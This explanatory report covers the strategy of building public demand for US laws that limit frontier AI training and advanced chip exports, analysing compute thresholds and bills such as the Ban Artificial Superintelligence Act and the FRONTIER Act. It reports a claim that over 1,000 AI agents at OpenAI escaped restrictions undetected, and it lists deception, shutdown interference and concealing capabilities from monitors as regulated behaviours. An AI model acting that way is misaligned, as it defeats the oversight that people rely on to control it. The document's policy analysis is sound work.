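# Public demand as a route to laws limiting frontier AI training and advanced GPU sales

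## What the strategy is and where it came from

Some people who want to slow the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence try to get voters to press legislators for laws limiting it. The laws would restrict the training of frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, and the sale of the advanced chips that developers need for that training. The strategy took shape between 2022 and 2025, mostly among people who feared that AI could escape human control or cause human extinction. Its main target is the United States, where the largest developers and the leading chip designers are based.

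### Training, compute and chips

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that a computer combines with an input to produce an output, such as the next word of a text. The weights start as random values, and training adjusts them automatically. The computer runs the network on a piece of data, measures how far the output is from the correct one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks, people or programs grade the attempts, and the computer uses the grades to adjust the weights further.

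Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations all this takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. An Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a common unit, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a single H100 would need some 1,700 years to train GPT-4. The original run took 90 to 100 days (Lee, 2025, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). To finish in that time, a developer would need more than 6,000 H100s working together. Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, as the largest known run. Training Grok 4 in the same 90 to 100 days would take around 150,000 H100s.

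Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so their fleets are larger still. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that five leading developers' fleets at the end of 2025 ranged from the equivalent of about 0.6 million H100s at SpaceXAI to 1.7 million at OpenAI. OpenAI's fleet drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes.

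That physical bulk makes chips attractive to a regulator. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. First, large clusters are detectable, because they fill big buildings and need power, cooling and permits. Second, chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Third, officials can count chips and measure their speed, which they cannot do with talent. Fourth, very few firms supply them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chipmaking; one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips; and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for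 data-centre GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. Those market positions date from 2020 to 2023. By Epoch AI's count, five cloud and internet companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Sastry and colleagues argued that rules on harmful uses, unlike limits on training, come too late for the worst risks. A finished model may need only a few dozen chips to run, and thieves can copy its weights, so a regulator could not find every copy. But the paper did not present controls on compute as a complete answer. Satellite images can show a data centre without showing what its computers are doing, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Any fixed compute threshold also becomes easier to reach as computing capacity grows. By Lee's estimate, the largest data centre in December 2025 could complete 23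 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, did not agree among themselves on which controls would be desirable. They listed slowing AI as one possible use of compute policy, alongside spreading access to chips more widely.

### From opinion to enforcement

The strategy is a chain of six links: opinion, salience, organised pressure, a bill, enactment and enforcement. Each has its own condition.

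1. Most voters have to favour limits on training and chip sales in particular, which is narrower than favouring "regulation". Their support also has to survive hearing what the limits would cost.
2. The issue needs salience, the weight people give it when they vote or act. Someone can tell a pollster that superhuman AI should wait and then choose a candidate on rent and petrol prices, and a legislator who knows this can safely do nothing.
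3. Groups have to turn concern into calls, meetings, donations and votes that particular legislators notice, and they have to do it against paid opposition. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among others, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*.
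4. A legislator has to introduce a bill that would do what the voters want. Its drafters must choose a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a duty or ban applies, or define which chips a seller may not send to whom. Public anger can also settle on a bill that leaves frontier training untouched.
5. In Washington the bill then has to get through committees, both chambers of Congress and the president's desk. The executive may be hostile whatever the polls show. In 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, dismissed the "existential risk" of AI, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* recounted.
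6. Once the law is in force, an agency has to be able to find the chips and see large training runs, keep the threshold current as algorithms improve, and deal with developers who move abroad or rent computing power there.

If each of the six conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, all six would hold about 12% of the time. In practice the conditions are not independent, since an accident that made AI a voting issue would make several of them more likely. Laws could also pass without all six, since legislators may restrict chip sales for national security reasons even if few voters have asked them to.

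### Origins, 2022 to 2025

For years, the people most worried about extinction from AI seldom discussed slowing it down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) described this reluctance as close to a taboo and argued against it. Two items on her long list of ways to slow AI make up most of the later strategy. One was to spread the message that AI was becoming dangerous, so that condemnation would influence job choices, company policies and national laws. The other was to reduce the available compute, for instance by regulating production and trade. She did not combine them into a plan, and she wrote that she had no strong view on whether anyone should carry out such measures. She argued that slowing AI deserved serious thought, since societies had held back many valuable technologies before, including nuclear energy, genetically modified food and human cloning.

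The standard objection was that a country which slowed down would lose an arms race. Grace answered with a small game in which two players, each with ten units, choose whether to build. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten, so building is always the better move. Grace then added a 50% chance that everything both players own is destroyed if one or both of them build. Building alone now loses one unit on average, while two players who both hold back lose nothing. If the other side builds, building loses six units on average and holding back loses ten. Each player's best move is therefore to do whatever the other does, which makes mutual restraint stable if each can trust the other to keep to it. Grace said the numbers were invented, and with a low enough chance of disaster the game becomes an arms race again. Much of the later dispute over national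 limits is about how high that chance is, and whether a rival government would estimate it to be the same.

Grace also thought the public would be easy enough to persuade, but her evidence was thin. It consisted of conversations with drivers, a make-up artist and her therapist, and a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5 to 10% chance of causing human extinction. She quoted a contrary forecast from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like new technology. He also thought that pushing for it would turn AI researchers against the people worried about safety.

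Three months later the argument became public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter's signatories, who numbered 27,565 by early May, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not. They also wanted regulators to track large pools of computing power. They objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", but they wanted labs, independent experts and policymakers to do the work during the pause and stated no role for voters.

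Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about AI for about twenty years, refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME the same month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms improved, and the tracking of every GPU sold. He also wanted governments to be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban, which drew much of the attention. The only hope he expressed came from friends' reports that when people outside the industry heard of the danger, their first reaction was that perhaps nobody should build such a thing. Within days he added that he did not expect governments to adopt his proposal.

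Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money, discussed public pressure as a strategy in the thread *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All*. One commenter contrasted two approaches, staying friendly with AI companies and getting governments to slow them down, and thought alarming the public was the most plausible way to do the second. The same commenter saw a risk that the warnings would lose credibility if several years then passed without a disaster. Another proposed writing good rules for hardware and then campaigning publicly for the best of them, first in the United States and then internationally.

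In May 2023, Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI, a standing organisation, in Utrecht. The open letter inspired its name, Fortune (2026) reported. The group's first protest, outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels, was aimed at governments as much as at the company. PauseAI (2023) wanted governments, especially the EU, to hold a summit on AI risk and pause development. Its goal, according to its *About Us* page, is a pause on frontier AI until developers can prove it safe and keep it under democratic control.

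Public consent became an explicit condition in October 2025, in a one-sentence statement organised by the Future of Life Institute. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* put their number above 50,000. The statement's brevity made it easier to attract such a broad group. It sets no compute threshold and no test for public buy-in, and one signatory, the computer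 scientist Stuart Russell, said it was not a ban or a moratorium in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures.

### Working inside or going to the public

Most AI safety advocates had instead joined frontier labs as safety researchers, advised governments, or lobbied quietly from think tanks. Transformer, an AI news outlet whose publisher receives donations from the Future of Life Institute, credited these efforts with transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order, a British institute that tests frontier models, safety provisions in the EU's AI Act, and more computing power for safety research within the labs. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

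Advocates who prefer to work with insiders have several objections to building a mass movement. The policy writer Anton Leicht argued that such a movement would resort to crude slogans, push unworkable proposals, and tie sober organisations to protesters whom officials regard as cranks. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, expected a broad anti-AI alliance to be swamped by passionate people who misunderstood the problem, and cited the dispute over data centres' water use. Others fear that AI will become a partisan issue, as climate change did in the United States. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US fears this too and wants to avoid it "at all costs", although a movement is drawn into contact with partisan politics as it grows.

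De Simone's case for going public starts from distrust of industry. Oil companies knew what fossil fuels did and lied about it, he argued, so campaigners should not let an industry set the terms of debate, and treating some AI labs as the good ones repeats that mistake. Another reason is that experts with good arguments are poorly placed to counter a nine-figure political fund, while large numbers of voters might be able to. Setbacks to the policies insiders won also support going public, but less than it may seem. A new president can revoke an executive order, but legislators also delayed the AI Act, which was a full statute. To do better, public demand has to last beyond the vote that passes a law.

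The two approaches can be combined. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, models his approach on the British campaign against the slave trade, which used both parliamentary manoeuvre and popular support. That campaign took twenty years to win its first ban, far longer than many AI campaigners think they have. By 2026 the division between the two camps had become less clear, as engineers and other staff at frontier companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A columnist for Deseret News (2026) welcomed the letter but said earlier appeals of this kind had made no difference at all. That is a fair assessment of their effect on training laws, though the 2023 letter did lead to a campaign organisation.

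In December 2026, restrictions on chip sales are close to becoming law in the United States, while limits on training, the other half of the programme, exist only as bills in committee. The US government was already controlling exports of advanced chips to China before PauseAI existed, because of rivalry and security concerns rather than a public campaign, so progress on chips is weak evidence that public demand works. Limits on training are a harder test because they would bind America's own leading companies.

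## Deciding what a training law should limit

Legislators have drafted training laws that differ so widely that a campaign asking only for "limits" could end up with almost any of them. Each draft specifies which developers it covers and what it prohibits them from doing. Coverage can depend on an amount of training compute, an amount of money, or what the model can do. The law can prohibit training, release, or only continuing after something has gone wrong.

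A pause above a compute threshold is the simplest design. The developer adds up the operations a planned training run will take, and if the total exceeds the threshold, the run may not begin until the pause ends. A superintelligence ban is permanent and depends on what the finished system could do, regardless of how much computing it took. Licensing lets a developer train or release a model once an official has approved it. Under an audit law the developer needs no permission, but outside inspectors check its precautions and an official can suspend a model that looks dangerous. A shutdown law requires only that the developer be able to switch its model off, and do so on the government's order.

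A pause, a ban or a licence to train can stop developers from building a dangerous model. Audits, shutdown orders and licences to release cost developers far less, but they act on models that already exist.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote the strictest of the American bills, which combines a ban, a pause and licensing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary from early September 2026, counts a system as superintelligence if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify it to do so. The second is that it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

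The wording was narrower when the sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, replaces "match or exceed" with "exceeds" and "a broad range" with "most domains". A prosecutor could have argued that models already on sale met the earlier test, since they equal skilled people at a broad range of office and programming tasks. That argument is harder to make under the later wording, but a court would still have to decide what a domain is, how many there are, and whether to compare the system with an average person or the best expert.

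The bill also bans systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar singled out "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

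In the near term, this list may restrict more than the ban it supports. Nobody has released a system that clearly exceeds people in most domains, but language models have misled people in tests and in ordinary use. If "deceive humans" covers any model that has misled a user, it covers all language models. If it means a settled tendency to deceive, someone has to devise a test for that tendency, and which companies may keep operating will depend on the results.

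The pause would begin at once and apply to "advanced AI development". Sanders and Casar's summary gives no end date, but says the pause would last until a new federal regulator is running and has established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The conditions in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, scientific agreement and public buy-in, were much more demanding. Tying the end of the pause to the regulator's rules gives whoever runs the regulator control over its length. A president could push out weak rules within months to end the pause, or leave the rules unfinished for years to prolong it.

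Licensing would follow the pause. Roll Call reported that firms would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* added that they would need government authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models. A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of expert advisers, would run the system. It would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it, and it would oversee the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

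Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Tom's Guide reported that the prison penalty applies to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

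The bill also directs the US government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that legislators in Britain have proposed a ban too.

### Audits, testing and an off switch

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which covered topics from AI literacy to international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. They then narrowed it to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, introduced on 23 July.

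The July text defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and it places more duties on larger developers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, every frontier developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an outside auditor each year to check that they follow it. For developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a government-licensed auditor judges whether the precautions are adequate.

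The FRONTIER Act treats precautions as "adequate" when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability and size of each into account. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve help with a weapon, serious misconduct without human oversight, or escape from control. A model with a real chance of killing thousands of people could therefore pass if the auditor expected enough good from it. PauseAI's demand for proof of safety is much stricter.

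The bill's strongest provision would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Foundation for American Innovation interprets this power as covering development as well as deployment. It is the only part of the bill that could stop a training run, and an official would have to recognize the danger beforehand. For ordinary violations, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a maximum fine of $1 million per violation per day.

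The bill would also preempt, or override, some state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the earlier draft could displace three state laws on frontier developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a critical commentary on the July text, identified them as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It described the July text's preemption as narrower because it covers only transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, but objected that the sponsors had dropped protection for whistleblowers, which had its own section in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Staff are often the first to know that a company has ignored its own safety plan, so dropping this protection also weakens the audits.

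The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu of California, would require less. It would apply to companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to stop the system running, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also have to report any incident within 15 days. Incidents include interference with a shutdown instruction, concealment of a capability from a monitor, and unintended conduct that kills ten people or does $100 million in damage.

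After an incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, as PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* also reported. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day, ten times the maximum for other violations.

An off switch helps only when someone knows to use it. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office reported in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. A switch also cannot reach copies of the weights that a developer has published or a thief has taken. Lieu's bill does not limit the size of the models a company may train.

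A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require federal testing before the release of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The bill text on congress.wiki defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer", so a model that its developer uses only in-house does not count as deployed, however powerful it is.

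### How much a compute threshold catches

Governments have already written compute thresholds into law, but these trigger safety and reporting duties rather than bans. The EU's AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both passed in 2025, use a threshold of 10^26 and mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

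| Law or bill | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Published safety plans, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | 10^26 operations, with higher tiers by revenue and spending | Reports, audits, possible emergency suspension |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 operations | Federal testing before release |
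| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million of computing power and $500 million in revenue | Ability to shut down, emergency orders |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability, and "advanced AI" for the pause | Permanent ban, pause, then licensing |

A developer that crosses one of these thresholds today has to file paperwork. Under a pause, it would have to stop training, so the choice of threshold would matter much more. Suppose a law paused all training above 10^25 operations, the lowest threshold in the table.

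In training, an H100 runs at about 40% of its full speed of 10^15 operations a second, or 4 × 10^14, because its processors spend much of the time waiting for data. A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 7 million chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need roughly 2,900 chips. At an illustrative rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $21 million.

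That is a lot of money for a university but very little for a frontier developer. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could do the run in about four hours. GPT-4 took twice as much compute as a limit of 10^25 operations would allow, and Grok 4 took fifty times as much. If frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest models of 2026 use around 2.5 × 10^27 operations, 250 times the limit. A pause at 10^25 would stop every leading developer from training a new flagship model. It would also apply to many second-tier companies whose models are far behind the frontier.

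At 10^26 FLOP, the same run costs about $210 million. GPT-4 would have been legal under that limit, and Grok 4 would have exceeded it by a factor of five. The higher limit spares most small companies, but it also lets a developer that wants to avoid the law use ten times as much compute.

The AI Kill Switch Act sets its threshold in dollars, at $100 million. At $3 a chip-hour, that buys about 5 × 10^25 operations, which falls between the other two thresholds. If the price of computing halves, a developer can do twice as many operations before the law applies, without any vote or ruling. Training in lower-precision arithmetic has a similar effect, since an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. The homeland security secretary would have to update the definitions every year and could correct for these changes, but without a correction they loosen the limit.

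A law can also count machines. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress to create a federal office for reviewing AI safety defined a covered data centre by a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second, about 100,000 H100s. A cluster of that size is easy to find, but it could finish a training run of 10^25 operations in three days. By counting machines, regulators can learn where large runs could happen, but they would still need the developer's records, or some way of checking them, to know whether one had happened.

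### Better algorithms

The most serious problem with any fixed threshold is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continues, then m months after a limit of T operations is set, developers will be able to stay within it and train a model that would have taken T × 2^(m/8) operations at the start. Two years is three halvings, so a developer that stays just under 10^25 operations could match a model that would have taken 8 × 10^25 two years before.

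Over the 45 months from GPT-4's release to December 2026, the same rate gives a factor of nearly 50. A new model trained with just under 10^25 operations could then be as good as one trained with 5 × 10^26 using the methods of early 2023, which is more than twenty times GPT-4's total. So even a pause that looks drastic in raw operations would hold back only the largest runs, while models below the limit would keep improving and could become much better than GPT-4.

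The obvious fix is to lower the limit as algorithms improve, as Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to fall to 10^24 in a little over two years and to 10^23 in about four and a half. A run of 10^23 operations needs about 29 H100s for 100 days, and a regulator who can spot a large cluster still cannot find every room with 29 chips. A falling limit therefore works for some years and then becomes unenforceable, unless progress in algorithms slows.

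The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold as technology changes, and can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk because of its capabilities. The AI Risk Evaluation Act allows a new definition if the energy secretary writes one and Congress approves it, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. The new definition could raise or lower the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act handles this problem worst. The July text lets the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but never lower it. The same clause directs officials to weigh "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency" and to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk. If better algorithms make a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations dangerous, officials would have to lower the threshold to cover it, which the clause forbids. The power to raise the threshold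 is useful because cheaper chips will bring more and more harmless models over 10^26 operations. Exempting those models by name or type would have solved that while still letting officials lower the threshold.

People who favour caps also argue that limiting large training runs should slow progress in algorithms, even if the cap is never adjusted. Developers find better algorithms by running experiments, and some improvements work only at large scale. This is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain, and a cap also gives researchers a strong reason to look for methods that need less compute.

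### Later training and computation at use

A compute threshold that counted only the first training run would miss much of the training that makes a current model capable. A company could stop that run just under the threshold and then continue with later rounds of training on graded tasks. The FRONTIER Act prevents this by adding fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modification to the total, and SB 53 does much the same. To apply such a rule, the regulator would have to rely on the developer's records of a series of runs that may stretch over a year. It might also have to decide what counts towards the total, such as the compute that another model used to write the training examples.

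A count of training operations leaves out the computation used to run a model after training. A developer can get the same weights to solve harder problems by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it make hundreds of attempts and keeping the best. The developer can also run thousands of copies at once as a team. None of this adds to the training total, so a model that was below the limit and harmless at release could become considerably more dangerous without further training.

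The bills deal with this only in part. The FRONTIER Act calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk after a "substantial modification", which includes a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as a new feature or the release of its weights. The AI Kill Switch Act addresses the problem more directly, since officials writing its rules would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a system down or cut its computing power during a crisis. Sanders and Casar wrote the ban around what a system can do and would have the department monitor models throughout their lives. On paper this is the most complete approach, because it applies wherever an ability came from, but it depends entirely on someone being able to measure that ability.

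### Judging a model before it exists

A company can calculate how many operations a planned training run will use from the size of the model and the amount of data, but not whether the model will exceed humans in most domains. Developers are regularly surprised by what their models can and cannot do. Under a superintelligence ban with prison as the penalty, they might learn only after training a model that they had broken the law. American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't give people fair notice of what is forbidden, and a ban that relied on the phrase "most domains" would be open to challenge on that ground.

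The second half of the definition, the capacity to disempower humanity, is even harder to apply. Examiners can't test for it by letting a system try, so they would have to infer it from narrower skills such as hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and they would disagree about which combinations of skills were enough. This half does, however, cover a system that is poor at most things but extremely good at breaking into computers, which the first half misses.

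Other drafters have defined the system differently. According to Congress Docket's summary, the AI Risk Evaluation Act's definition combines superhuman cognitive performance with long-term autonomous operation. The organisers of the 2025 statement compared the system with all humans. The choice of comparison matters because a system could surpass an average person in most domains years before it surpassed the best specialist in each.

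Sanders and Casar's bill addresses the charge of vagueness in several ways. The precursor list gives examiners specific abilities to look for before a system reaches superintelligence. Companies must also submit plans before development, so disputes would arise while they can still change course. If Tom's Guide is right that prison applies to reckless violations, a developer who took proper care but was surprised by the result would not go to jail. Sanders's office also pointed out that the companies had accepted this kind of test themselves. Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop development if a model became too dangerous to handle safely, and Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. A company that can recognise such a model well enough to make that promise would struggle to argue that the idea is meaningless in a statute.

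That reply has some merit, but a company that writes its own test can also interpret it generously. A regulator needs a test that will hold up in court against a developer with billions of dollars at stake, and the science is not yet advanced enough to provide one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a federal framework proposed by OpenAI and found that its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits relied on methods "that do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act's auditors and the examiners in a new AI department would face the same problem. The Act's drafters seem to have expected this, since an auditor must explain how its methods will keep up with the technology and can lose its licence if they become obsolete. Those rules protect the public from a bad test without ensuring that anyone develops a good one.

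Supporters of a ban argue the opposite, that if nobody can tell in advance whether a system will be controllable, the safe course is not to build it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who endorsed the bill, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which also campaigns on the danger, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

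A legislator who accepts the case for stopping would do better to combine a compute threshold with a capability test than to use either alone. With a threshold, a company knows before it spends anything that it needs permission, and officials can check the arithmetic. Officials then use the capability test to decide whether to give permission, and the test can also catch a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. Such a law would still stop some large models that are harmless, and officials would find some of the dangerous smaller models only after someone had trained them.

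## Deciding how to restrict chip sales

Limits on chip sales can serve two aims. One is to keep advanced AI chips away from a rival country, which for US policymakers means China. The other is to limit how much computing power anyone can gather, including American companies. Both need a definition of an advanced chip, licences, checks on buyers and a way to locate chips. But the aims can conflict. While customers want more chips than TSMC can make, a chip that Nvidia is barred from selling in Shanghai goes to a data centre in Texas instead, and the world's total computing power stays the same.

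The bills closest to passage serve the first aim, and their sponsors say so. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, presents his AI OVERWATCH Act as a way to win a race with the Chinese Communist Party. People who want a pause still have a reason to support such bills, since China would take longer to catch up with fewer chips if America slowed down. But the bills would not require American developers to spend that extra time on safety.

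| Measure | What it would do | Whose computing power it limits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Require licences for chip sales to China and some other countries, and ban sales of the newest chips | China's | Agreed for the final defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location or inventory checks on exported chips | China's | Agreed for the final defence bill |
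| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chipmaking tools | China's | Agreed for the final defence bill |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let officials license the renting of chips | China's | Passed by the House |
| Commerce rule on data centres | Require licences for large-scale renting abroad | China's | In force |
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first refusal | China's, while adding to America's | Dropped in 2025 |
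| SCALE Act | Tie exports to the quality and quantity of China's chips | China's | Discussion draft |
| Registration, customer checks and cluster caps | Track or limit large holdings | Everyone's | Proposals |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act | Halt construction and most chip exports | Everyone's | In committee |

### How export rules define a chip

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS, decides which chips need an export licence. Its main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

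TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip works on. Including it stops a seller from changing a chip's score by quoting its speed in a different number format. An H100 can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a TPP of 15,832. These are peak speeds, more than twice what a developer gets in training.

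| Chip | 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20, made for China | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s |
| RTX 4090, a gaming card | 330 trillion | about 5,300 | 1,000 GB/s |
| H100 | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 3,350 GB/s |
| H200 | 989.5 trillion | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s |
| B200, of the newer Blackwell generation | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | about 8,000 GB/s |

The main threshold on the export control list is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100 and H200 each have more than three times that. BIS also divides a chip's TPP by its area in square millimetres to get its performance density. Without that second test, a seller could replace one large chip with several small ones that each stayed under the limit. In 2023 BIS also began requiring notification for some chips just below the main threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries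 Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall below these thresholds. The lower tier begins at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it narrowly misses both. Yet it moves data to and from memory faster than an H100, which matters when a model is answering questions because the chip has to keep reading the model's weights from memory. This makes the H20 good for running finished models, even though it is poor for training them, and a limit based on TPP alone doesn't account for how well a chip runs models. In 2025 the government addressed this for the H20 alone by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence.

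The newest Commerce rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is triggered when the chips a data centre provides to a customer have a combined TPP of 12,000,000. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them reach that total. This is close to the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributed to TechCrunch.

### Licences and the ban on Blackwell chips

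The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced on 30 April, sorts data-centre chips into two groups. Sellers would need a licence to sell "covered" chips to any company based in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to its subsidiaries elsewhere. This group includes chips that meet the lower-tier thresholds, which the H20 narrowly misses, and any chip with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s or more, so the H20 would also need a licence.

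"Restricted" chips are those with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or a density of 21 or more in all but the smallest chips. BIS would have to refuse every application for a licence to sell them. The H200 is below this limit and the B200 is far above it. For chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, the ban starts at a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia could therefore get a licence to sell China an H200 but not a new chip half as fast.

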